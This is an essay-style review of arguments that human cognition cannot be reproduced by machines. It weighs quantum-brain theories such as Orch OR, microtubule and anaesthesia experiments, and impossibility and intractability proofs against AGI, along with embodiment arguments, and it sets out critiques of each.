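When many molecules share an excitation in step, they can emit its light much sooner than one molecule would, an effect called *superradiance*. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024) calculated how strong this effect could be in structures with more than 100,000 tryptophans, such as bundles of microtubules in a nerve fibre. One example was the centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules that helps to organise the cell. In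 a perfectly regular centriole, the brightest shared state would emit light around 3,600 times as fast as a single tryptophan. When they let the tryptophans' energies vary at random by about as much as heat would cause, the speed-up fell to around 20 times.

The researchers could run the experiment only on tubulin and microtubules, because larger structures scattered too much light and were hard to purify. At two ultraviolet wavelengths, they measured the *quantum yield*, the percentage of absorbed photons that a sample gives back as light.

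| Sample | Yield at 280 nm | Yield at 295 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Tryptophan in solution | 12.4% | 11.4% |
| Tubulin | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Microtubules | 17.6% | 14.7% |

Microtubules also scatter light, so their figures are midpoints between an upper and a lower limit. Even so, the yield clearly rose when tubulin assembled into microtubules, as Babcock and colleagues had predicted.

Superradiance is one of two possible explanations. An excited tryptophan either emits light or loses its energy in another way, mostly as heat, and the yield depends on which happens faster. A rise from 10.6 to 17.6 per cent could mean that emission became 1.8 times as fast, or that the losses became 44 per cent slower. Measuring how long the emission lasts would help to tell these apart, but Babcock and colleagues didn't do so, partly because the glow doesn't fade in a simple way. They argue that slower losses are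 unlikely, because losses seem to increase when tryptophan becomes part of tubulin. That increase is a problem for their model, which predicted a slightly higher yield for tubulin than for loose tryptophan, whereas the measured yield was lower.

Even if the explanation is superradiance, superradiance from a network holding a single excitation is poor evidence for computation, because the equations for ordinary radio antennas transmitting in step give the same kind of speed-up. Gassab and colleagues suggest a more modest role, in which spreading the energy of ultraviolet light might protect cells from damage. They also warn that a calculation can give an excitation some chance of being found at each of many tryptophans even when the excitation isn't in a superposition across them.

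It's also unclear what would excite the tryptophans inside the dark skull. A photon at 280 nanometres carries more than 160 times the typical heat energy kT at body temperature, so heat will almost never excite them. Babcock and colleagues point to the extremely weak light that living cells give off during some chemical reactions, but admit it is far from clear how this light, the cell's metabolism and tryptophan networks are connected.

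*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes to repeat the yield measurements with isoflurane, propofol and xenon, this time recording how long the emission lasts, and to replace particular tryptophans with other amino acids. If superradiance is responsible for the higher yield, replacing the right tryptophans should reduce it. These would be good tests of the optical claim, though they wouldn't show that a neuron uses the effect for anything.

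### Microtubules and anaesthesia

Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested whether microtubules matter for anaesthesia. They gave eight male rats epothilone B, a cancer drug that makes microtubules more stable and enters the brain well. In each session a rat breathed the anaesthetic isoflurane at 4 per cent, and the researchers timed how long it took until the rat could no longer turn over within 30 seconds of being put on its back. This took an average of 69 seconds longer after the drug than before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of the eight rats took longer after the drug. The people timing the rats didn't know when the animals had received it.

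The result depends a good deal on a few long times. When Khan and colleagues left out eight outliers, the confidence interval became 13 to 43 seconds, much smaller but still above zero.

All the sessions with epothilone came after the sessions without it, so the rats may instead have been getting used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this could account for about 40 of the 69 seconds. They also repeatedly anaesthetised four other rats without giving them epothilone. These rats also took 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness in the late sessions than in the early ones, although over a longer period. After a break of 41 days, their times increased by 4.5 seconds a day, exactly the rate in the treated rats after their injections. Epothilone may still have had an effect, but the study would have been much more convincing with a second group that received dummy injections on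 the same schedule.

Follow-up studies make some effect more likely. According to Ma and Wang, a later study in mice broadly replicated the result with different microtubule drugs. Another found that surgical patients who had previously received taxanes, cancer drugs that stabilise microtubules, differed from other patients in their sensitivity to inhaled anaesthetics. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier study of breast cancer surgery in which patients treated with taxanes had a larger rise in blood pressure at the incision and needed more opioid painkillers, but not more anaesthetic. Taxanes often damage nerves and cause pain, which could explain the greater need for painkillers without any change in how anaesthesia works.

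Wiest (2025), whose laboratory did the rat study, argues in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* that microtubules may be the main target of inhaled anaesthetics. The argument relies on two old observations. The strength of an inhaled anaesthetic closely follows how well it dissolves in olive oil (the Meyer-Overton correlation). And half a dose of one gas plus half a dose of another usually works like a full dose, even when the two gases affect a particular ion channel very differently. This suggests that the gases all act at one kind of site. A computer model of binding to tubulin also predicted the strengths of several gases, and Wiest says no other proposed target can match this.

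The correlation can't single out tubulin, though, because a greasy pocket in another protein could also produce it. Luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, has no known role in consciousness, but in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb found that anaesthetics inhibit it at concentrations close to those that anaesthetise animals.

There is also good evidence that anaesthetics act on other targets. *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* describes isoflurane as working mainly by strengthening GABA-A receptors, proteins through which neurons reduce each other's activity. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* reports that mice with an altered version of a calcium channel, which isoflurane can't activate, were resistant to the gas. Defects in the cell's energy supply also change sensitivity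 to anaesthetics in worms and mice, though *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* warns that no single mechanism of this kind explains all anaesthetics. Wiest accepts that GABA receptors contribute.

Microtubules may well be one target among several. But to support a quantum theory, researchers would also have to rule out explanations based on the ordinary things microtubules do for neurons. One of these is delivering materials to synapses, but Wiest argues that isoflurane's known effects on synapses don't appear to involve microtubules. That is a reason to doubt one classical explanation, but an unexplained drug effect isn't evidence of a superposition.

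### Isotopes and Posner molecules

Fisher's proposal that entangled phosphorus nuclei coordinate neurons is easier to test. Isotopes of an element have nearly the same chemistry but can differ in nuclear spin, so if the brain relies on spins, swapping one isotope for another should affect how it works.

Ma and Wang describe an experiment on calcium, the other main ingredient of Posner molecules. The experimenters injected a calcium-binding substance into the fluid-filled spaces of mouse brains, which deepened anaesthesia. Adding calcium back reversed the effect, with no significant difference between calcium-40, which has no nuclear spin, and calcium-43, which has one. This counts against the idea that spins in Posner molecules affect consciousness, though the study was small and could have missed a small difference.

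Other isotopes do seem to matter. Xenon is an anaesthetic, and researchers have reported that xenon-129, which has nuclear spin, differs in strength from xenon-132, which doesn't. Lithium-6 and lithium-7 have had different effects on animal behaviour. They also have different effects on how calcium phosphate forms solid particles in a test tube, which the experimenters attributed to the isotopes' different masses. A lighter atom vibrates with more energy even in its lowest state, and this slightly changes how readily it bonds.

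Spin could also act through *radical pairs*, two molecules that each have an unpaired electron. Whether the pair reacts depends on how the electrons' spins are related, and a nearby nuclear spin can alter that relation. Many biologists suspect that birds sense the Earth's magnetic field this way. Radical pairs are a real quantum effect, but they affect the rest of the cell only by making a reaction faster or slower. None of the isotope results requires entanglement between neurons.

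It is also unclear whether Posner molecules could keep spins entangled for long. Some calculations found that the molecules would shield their phosphorus spins well, but later ones found less symmetrical shapes and much shorter-lived entanglement. Ma and Wang report that nobody has directly observed entangled spins in a Posner molecule, either in a test tube or in an animal.

### Signals in brain scanners

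The boldest experimental claim came in 2022, when Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez reported signs of entanglement in the brains of living people. MRI scanners detect how the spins of hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water, respond to radio pulses. Kerskens and López Pérez chose pulses meant to suppress the usual signal and leave only a weaker one that depends on pairs of spins. In awake volunteers, they saw this signal rise and fall with the heartbeat. It faded in some people who fell asleep, and in a later study its quality was related to performance on a short-term memory task.

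One test for quantum effects in the brain is based on proposals for testing whether gravity is quantum. If two quantum objects don't interact directly but something else entangles them, that third thing can't be entirely classical. So if an unknown process in the brain entangles the nuclear spins in the brain's water, that process must be quantum too.

It isn't clear that the signal involves entanglement. Physicists have long known that the combined magnetic field of distant nuclei produces signals of this type in ordinary liquids. Each heartbeat also moves the blood and makes the whole brain pulsate, and both effects change when someone falls asleep. A published critique raised these points and added that small changes to the scanner's pulse settings can create or remove such signals. Wiest writes that the critic offered no classical explanation of the result, but Ma and Wang's description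 of the critique includes several possible ones.

Kerskens and Pérez replied that their controls were adequate and asked other centres to repeat the work. Ma and Wang found no independent, peer-reviewed replication and recommend running the same pulses on a test object, on anaesthetised animals and after death. The test object would need liquid pumped through it rhythmically, because critics suspect that this kind of movement explains the result.

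### A search for radiation from collapse

None of these experiments looked for the collapse that Penrose's theory needs. The physicist Lajos Diósi had proposed a closely related theory in which gravity also makes superpositions collapse. In his version, collapse gives particles tiny random kicks, which make charged particles give off radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues searched for this radiation with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where a mountain shields the equipment from most cosmic rays. Gassab and colleagues report that the search refuted Diósi's prediction. They add that Penrose's own version involves no such radiation, so the search did not rule it out.

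The experiment couldn't have detected the collapse Penrose proposes, so it didn't rule that collapse out. A direct test would put a small object in two places at once and see whether the superposition ends after the time Penrose's formula gives. For collapse to happen within a second or so, the object would have to be far heavier than anything physicists have yet put into such a state. A positive result would confirm that the collapse happens, but not that its results are non-computable.

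### Whether the evidence supports Orch OR

*Conscious active inference II* (Wiest and Puniani, 2025) sets out what a theory like Orch OR has to show. Microtubules must support a large quantum state at body temperature. That state and the electrical activity in the neuron's membrane must be able to influence each other. The state must also extend across many neurons, because the sights and sounds of a single moment involve cells all over the cortex.

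As evidence for the quantum state, Wiest and Puniani cite superradiance, which they say decisively shows collective quantum effects at room temperature. Even if they are right, those effects involve a brief excitation of purified microtubules by ultraviolet light, which is very different from a superposition of electric dipoles that lasts long enough for computation.

Their evidence for the influence on the membrane comes from Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, which reported that stimulating vibrations in the microtubules of cultured neurons changed the timing of the neurons' firing. Ma and Wang take this result seriously but say that other laboratories still need to confirm it. Vibrations alone aren't evidence of quantum effects, since bridges and wine glasses also vibrate at natural frequencies.

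The case for a state that spans many neurons depends mostly on the MRI signals. Babcock and colleagues only speculated that nerve fibres guide light between distant superradiant structures, calling this a "tantalizing possibility".

Wiest also argues from human behaviour. People's answers to two questions can depend on the order in which they hear them, and people sometimes judge it more probable that someone is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which breaks the rules of probability. Formulas borrowed from quantum theory describe these patterns well. But psychologists can use the formulas without assuming anything about what happens inside neurons, a distinction that Arias-Carrión, Ortega-Robles and Manjarrez (2026) insist on in *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*. Wiest himself calls such findings circumstantial.

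Arias-Carrión and colleagues conclude that no study has yet demonstrated entanglement, long-lived coherence or collapse in neural tissue by the standards physicists apply to controlled quantum systems. They add that complicated classical dynamics can reproduce many of the supposed quantum signatures. Ma and Wang are more sympathetic to Orch OR and praise it for making testable predictions, but they say that most of the evidence comes from outside the living brain.

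Cheung (2026), in *Transient entanglement in minimal open XXZ spin chains*, simulated up to ten interacting quantum units in a noisy environment and found that stronger interactions produced more entanglement for a short time. In the same study, a classical model of synchronising oscillators also became more orderly as the interactions grew stronger. Comparison with classical models matters because an experimenter who saw only that trend couldn't tell which kind of system produced it.

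There is reasonable evidence that microtubules affect anaesthesia, suggestive evidence that they have collective optical effects, and hardly any evidence that they carry out quantum computations. Stronger evidence could still emerge, and its implications for machines would depend on the kind of quantum effect it revealed.

### Chemistry, randomness and faster computation

If quantum mechanics matters in the brain only through chemistry, nothing changes for machines, because a program needs only the reaction rates. To include radical pairs in a model of a neuron, for example, a programmer might make a rate depend on the magnetic field. Quantum randomness makes no difference either, since a simulation can use random numbers with the same probabilities.

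A quantum computation in the brain would be more significant, because simulating one can take an enormous amount of computation. A *qubit*, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Describing it takes two numbers, called amplitudes, one for each possibility. Two qubits have four possibilities (00, 01, 10 and 11) and need four amplitudes. Each further qubit doubles the count, so a program that stores the whole state of n qubits needs 2<sup>n</sup> amplitudes.

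A full description of the state of 50 qubits requires 2<sup>50</sup> amplitudes, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Each amplitude is a complex number that takes 16 bytes at the usual precision, so the full list fills about 18 petabytes, or 18,000 one-terabyte drives. With 51 qubits the list fills 36,000 drives, and with 300 there are more amplitudes than atoms in the observable universe.

Yet the calculation itself is routine. Each step of a quantum computation replaces the amplitudes with sums and multiples of the old ones, and a person could do the same arithmetic with pencil and paper. Some methods need far less memory because they add up the contributions to an answer one at a time, but the time they take can still grow exponentially. A quantum computer therefore can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't, though it can get some answers much sooner.

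If the brain worked this way, simulating it might require a quantum computer. As of 2026, several quantum computers have more than a hundred qubits, but errors limit how many steps they can run. Google showed with its 105-qubit Willow chip, announced in December 2024, that spreading one unit of information over more physical qubits can reduce its error rate. Long calculations will need much more of this error correction.

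An ordinary computer might not have to simulate the brain, since it could do the same tasks by another method. The known quantum speed-ups are for specific problems. Shor's algorithm factors huge numbers exponentially faster than any known classical method, and Grover's algorithm can find one marked item among a million in about 800 steps, while an ordinary search would need half a million on average. People are very bad at factoring huge numbers and no better at searching unsorted lists than expected without a quantum speed-up, which would be odd if brains contained quantum computers.

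Wiest thinks the advantage may be in memory instead. In a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each neuron is either on or off, 100 neurons can reliably store only 15 or 20 patterns. Wiest cites a design that combines such a network with Grover's algorithm to store exponentially more patterns. This might be an advantage over a Hopfield network, but computers can store information in other ways. An ordinary laptop can hold millions of documents and find the right one from a few words the user remembers.

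### Collapse that no program can follow

Of these possibilities, only Penrose's non-computable collapse would put human abilities beyond every ordinary computer, and it would have to affect what people can do, not just what they experience. Quantum computers of present design couldn't match those abilities either. In principle, a computer could still use a table listing a person's every response, but the table would be impossibly large.

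Even then, the limit would apply only to machines that work by computation. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose left open the possibility of building a genuinely intelligent device, but argued that a computer couldn't control it. He thought the device would have to use the same physical process that produces awareness in people. Since physics has no theory of that process, he considered it too early to speculate about whether or when such a device could be built.

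Engineers who wanted to try could easily get microtubules, since Kalra's and Babcock's teams both bought their tubulin as a powder from a commercial supplier. But nobody could tell the engineers how to arrange the tubulin, how to protect the superposition for long enough, or what rule the collapse is supposed to follow.

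## Arguments that human cognition cannot be modelled, learned or separated from a body

Many critics of AI accept that the brain is an ordinary physical system but deny that people can build a machine to match it. Some argue that nobody can get a good enough model of human intelligence. Others argue that a machine could never learn it from examples in a reasonable time. Still others argue that human intelligence depends on having a living body.

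### Intelligence as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith restated the argument in October 2026. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and approximately.
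3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce the behaviour of human intelligence.

They use "complex system" to mean a system with many parts that depend on one another. Energy flows through it and keeps it from settling into equilibrium, and the range of states it can be in changes over time. They contrast such systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. By their definition, a living organism is a complex system, but even a very complicated chess program is a logic system. They say faster computers wouldn't help, because there would still be no model for the computers to run.

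Their formal case relies on the idea of an *ergodic* process. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at a huge number of cases at once. For a quantity X that varies with time, this means

(1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows

The left side is the average over a single history, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times gets an average close to 3.5, and so do a million people who each roll it once. In a *non-ergodic* process, the average over one history may never settle, or may settle at a different value from the average over all histories.

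Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by a factor of (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 a round. But a player who wins half the rounds loses about 5 per cent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If every player starts with £100, their average wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but a typical player has 52 pence. Only about one player in seven has made a profit, and a few enormous fortunes pull up the average.

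Landgrebe and Smith think that non-ergodic processes defeat machine learning. Engineers train a network f by reducing its average error on n examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

where ℓ measures how far the network's answer f(x<sub>i</sub>) is from the right answer y<sub>i</sub>. Statisticians can guarantee that the error will probably stay small on new cases, given enough examples, but only if the new cases come from the same probability distribution. Human life keeps producing situations from a different distribution, Landgrebe and Smith argue, so the guarantee never applies.

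However, the gamble shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model. A few lines of code simulate it exactly. A program trained on a few thousand tosses would learn the odds and the two multipliers, which would hold for every later toss. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is too simple to stand for real complex systems, which lack such regular patterns. In that case, irregularity makes those systems hard to model, and showing that a system is non-ergodic doesn't show that it is impossible to model.

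A machine can also perform well without the guarantee. Someone who learned to drive in Oslo has no statistical guarantee of coping with traffic in Cairo, but much of what they learned still applies there. Only tests can show how well a machine's training carries over to new situations.

### Their answer to the simulation argument

A common reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that a universal computer could simulate the brain, as Deutsch's principle implies. They answer that the principle is unproven and wouldn't help even if it were true, because nobody can obtain the equations and the starting state that a simulation would need. They don't claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody had both. A simulation from basic physics would need the quantum state of about 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, together with the surroundings that exchange energy and information with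 the brain. Even one byte per particle would fill 100 trillion one-terabyte drives, and a full quantum description would take far more.

This is a good objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle, but matching the brain's function doesn't require such a copy. Heat constantly rearranges the brain's molecules, yet people can still do long division, so abilities like this can't depend on the exact arrangement. A simulation could therefore leave out a great deal of detail, just as weather forecasters track the pressure, wind and temperature of large blocks of air and ignore individual molecules.

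Nobody yet knows how much detail a working model of a brain could leave out. Landgrebe and Smith think that intelligence needs the whole system to function, and point out that psychoactive drugs impair thinking even though they disturb only part of it. But these drugs change how neurons signal to each other, so their effects show that signalling matters and don't show that a model would need to include every particle.

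They also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path through a non-ergodic process, and wouldn't predict what an open environment will do next. That is true, but brains can't predict this either, so a simulation could match human performance without doing so. A simulated accountant would have to do the accounts without knowing next year's news, as human accountants do.

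Another common reply to Landgrebe and Smith cites the universal approximation theorem, which several mathematicians proved around 1990. The theorem shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith point out that it doesn't provide a way to find the right connection strengths from a finite number of examples. It also covers only a fixed function, while the right response to a situation may change as the world does. They are right that the theorem can't show that training will succeed. It shows only that the size and form of neural networks are no obstacle in principle.

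### Whether a machine needs a perfect model

Landgrebe and Smith claim that artificial general intelligence is logically impossible, as is a program that solves the halting problem. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, finds no proof of this in their book. In his view, they show at most that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems completely. They answer that a complete model would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled such an advance out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

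Rapaport's more important reply is that AI may not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers are far less reliable than that. Every model leaves things out, and Rapaport argues that thinking would be impossible otherwise, because someone who tried to take in every detail of a street could never cross it. People act on partial models and make mistakes, and a machine that did the same would only have to perform within the human range. He also notes that people build steam engines, even though Landgrebe and Smith list them among the systems that resist full mathematical analysis.

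Landgrebe and Smith's account of intelligence supports Rapaport here. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. So the brain, a physical system with limited experience, copes with surroundings that nobody can fully model. Either it does so without an adequate model of them, in which case a machine might too, or it has an adequate model, in which case such models are possible.

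People who argue that cognition cannot be modelled could answer that the brain copes without running any model, whereas a computer can only run models. But this uses "model" in two senses. Every program is a piece of mathematics, but it doesn't have to be a model *of* a brain. The best chess programs, for example, don't model a grandmaster's neurons. Even if nobody can model the brain, some other kind of program might still respond to new situations as well as people do.

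Rapaport agrees with them on one point, that statistical learning in neural networks probably won't be enough for AGI by itself. He expects AGI to need explicit reasoning and memory as well, and says nobody has shown that these are uncomputable.

Landgrebe and Smith distrust most published test scores because test answers often leak into training data, but they predict that machines will fail on sequences of words or symbols absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is false, because almost any long question a user types is a new sequence, and language models answer many of them well. A fairer reading is that machines will fail on new *kinds* of problem, which researchers can test by writing problems unlike any in the training data.

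### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) concede more than Landgrebe and Smith do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so that some program behaves as people do. But they claim to prove that no machine learning method could find such a program in a feasible amount of time.

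They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it, and the data contain no errors. Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, that has a reasonable chance of satisfying

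Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B<sub>s</sub> contains those that people might show in situation s, and n is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 replies suit each situation, random guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better.

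Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this easy-looking task is *NP-hard*. Anyone with a fast method for an NP-hard problem could also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as fitting hundreds of exams into a timetable without clashes. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

The proof starts from another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of samples, each pairing a string of binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. Either some small, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly from the string, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard.

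Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that always succeeded at her task. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. She treats each string as a "situation" and its single digit as the "behaviour", and gives the samples to her learning method.
2. She tests the resulting program on new samples.
3. She repeats this several times and keeps the program that scores best.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect small program must exist. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none exists.

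All of this would be fast, so Dr Ingenia would have a fast solution to an NP-hard problem. If no such solution exists, her learning method can't exist either.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems must be "wrong in exponentially many situations", however impressive they look, and that any systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" rather than anything like human minds. They say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. They add that modelling language, vision and reasoning separately wouldn't avoid the problem, because combining the parts into a whole mind would then be intractable.

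### The gap in the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof changes the data. Dr Ingenia wanted a method that learns from human behaviour, but in the proof she gives it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method could work very well on human behaviour and fail on those samples, in which case the contradiction does not follow.

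The proof works only if the learning method must succeed on every set of data that a computer could generate in a reasonable time, with human behaviour as just one case among very many. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can learn everything. Secure encryption relies on this, since a good cipher produces text whose pattern nobody can learn from examples. Human behaviour has far more structure than such text. For instance, a record of human chess games contains mostly legal moves by players who are trying to win.

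Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the same proof to a task that machines have already learned. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, every step still works. Yet a neural network learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The proof would also imply that no machine could learn the trivial task of telling dark images from bright ones.

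A defender might say that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm, including a cipher. Guerzhoy answers that the algorithm may be easier to learn if the data include the intermediate steps on the paper. People may also carry out only algorithms that are already known, or close to known ones. If the data leave out a secret key, a machine's failure to predict the encrypted message is no evidence about its intelligence, because no human could predict the message either.

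Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that their result is a lower bound on the real difficulty, because Dr Ingenia has perfect data and other advantages that real engineers lack. These advantages do make her task easier, but her learning method must also work on every kind of data, which makes her task harder than any real engineer's. The result therefore isn't a lower bound.

They don't appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. He says the appendix to their paper does require a learning method that works "regardless of the distribution". If that is what they meant, the theorem may be correct, but it concerns a universal learner that nobody needs to build. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to show that learning human behaviour is tractable. That would depend on facts about human behaviour that nobody has put into mathematical form.

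The theorem also concerns imitation, while a functional match requires only doing tasks as well as people do. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without examples of human games. Engineers can also combine learned parts with hand-written ones.

### Evolution and childhood as counterexamples

Evolution produced human cognition by trial and error, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that reproducing it is hopeless.

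Still, evolution isn't a strict counterexample to the theorem. It took more than three billion years and an enormous number of organisms to produce human intelligence, and a problem can be intractable in general even if one case of it has been solved. We also can't infer from our own existence that the solution was easy to find. If intelligent life had evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone wondering about it would still be on that planet. Van Rooij and colleagues mainly argue against the claim that AGI is inevitable and close, and evolution's success is compatible with AGI taking a very long time.

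Children show that at least one kind of physical system can learn human-level behaviour from a limited number of examples in a feasible time. By the age of 20, a person has been awake for little more than 100,000 hours, and most people that age can argue, tell jokes, plan a journey and learn a trade. Children can do this because they only have to learn from the world they live in, not from every possible set of data.

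Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution has already shaped a child's brain, and that finding such a starting point is the intractable part. That is a different claim, which may be true but which their theorem doesn't establish. Researchers call the built-in tendencies that make some things easier for a system to learn than others its *inductive biases*. Engineers have found useful ones before. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which makes photographs much easier for them to learn from. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right biases for AGI, but says no one has proved that finding them is mathematically impossible.

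### Skill without rules

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that much of human intelligence is unconscious practical know-how, so nobody could ever collect training data for it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known argument of this kind. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI researchers were trying to write intelligence down as a set of facts and rules.

Dreyfus argued that skilled people don't work by following rules, and that any rule would need another rule to determine when it applies, and so on without end. People avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing make some things in a situation stand out as important. A computer has none of these, so Dreyfus thought it would be unable to pick out the relevant facts from the endless number that might matter.

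Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later argued that a machine following rules might become competent but would never become an expert. They used driving and chess as examples. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor recommended, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without thinking of a rule. A chess master similarly sees a good move at a glance. The brothers therefore expected a machine following rules to fail at driving in busy traffic and at chess played too fast for calculation.

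This was a good criticism of the programs of the time, but neural networks largely avoid it, because nobody writes the rules of the skill into them. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described a network that chooses a chess move from the current position without searching ahead. It reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people, after training on millions of positions that a conventional chess program had evaluated. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers through traffic in several American cities, though they rely on detailed maps and can ask remote staff for advice. The computers in these cars do follow rules, but mostly rules for multiplying and adding numbers. Cars and robots can also record what their sensors detect and how a human operator moves them, which provides training data for skills that nobody can put into words.

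Dreyfus recognised in 1992 that neural networks escape his objection about rules, but he argued that a network would generalise from its examples as people do only if it shared human needs and had a body like ours. Some evidence supports this. Researchers can change a photograph of a panda so slightly that people notice nothing, yet an image-recognition network will confidently label it a gibbon. But a system that generalises differently from people isn't necessarily worse at the task overall, and such mistakes don't show that only a human-like body could prevent them.

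### Being in the world

In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revived Dreyfus's argument to address neural networks. He argued that people learn what things mean by growing up in a culture and acting on the world, while a computer only processes data about the world. He thought causation was a particular problem for computers, because data can show that two things occur together without showing that one causes the other.

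A machine should then fail at questions about what would have happened if something had been different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work Fjelland discusses, gives the example of a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot on a captain's signal. If one soldier had decided not to shoot, the prisoner would still have died, because the other would have fired. To work this out, one has to change one event in the story and decide which others would stay the same.

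Language models do reasonably well at what-if questions. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 answered 92 per cent of a set of them correctly, though it may have seen similar questions in its training data. The model also learned about causes from people who had acted in the world, and there is reason to doubt that it could have done so without them. But this dependence doesn't show that a machine can't do the task, since people also learn most of what they know about volcanoes and viruses from others.

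Physical work in unfamiliar places is a harder test. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. The robots made plenty of mistakes that a person wouldn't, which is evidence that this kind of work is difficult for machines. But their partial success is hard to reconcile with the claim that a computer can't deal with the everyday world at all.

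It's also unclear how much of a body the argument requires. The Irish writer Christy Brown had severe cerebral palsy and could control little except his left foot, yet he became a successful novelist. He had senses, needs and a large family, so he was in the world in Fjelland's sense. But his case suggests that a person can develop a rich understanding of human life without much skilled movement. If the argument depends on needs and upbringing, giving a computer robot arms wouldn't satisfy Fjelland, and he would have to say which tasks a machine without needs or an upbringing must fail.

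### Noticing new uses for objects

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, do describe such a task. They use the psychologist James Gibson's term *affordance* for something that an object allows an animal to do. A chair affords sitting, but it also affords reaching a high shelf or wedging a door shut. Their own example is an engine block, which someone could use as a paperweight or to crack open a coconut. The argument has four steps:

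1. Solving open-ended problems often requires noticing a new use for an object.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, or deduce the new ones from the old.
3. An algorithm can work only with possibilities that its designers have built in.
4. So no algorithm can notice a genuinely new use.

They add that organisms notice affordances because they have goals of their own, above all staying alive, whereas a machine has only the goals its designers gave it.

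Language models should therefore be bad at thinking of unusual uses for ordinary objects, which psychologists have long used as a test of creativity. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers were more original on average, though the best human answers were as good or better. This is only partial evidence against the prediction, because a chatbot may be repeating uses it has read about, and suggesting a use is easier than carrying it out.

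Some machines have found uses for objects that their designers hadn't expected. In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained simulated players to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. After many millions of games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to get over the hiders' walls, which the designers hadn't known their simulated physics allowed.

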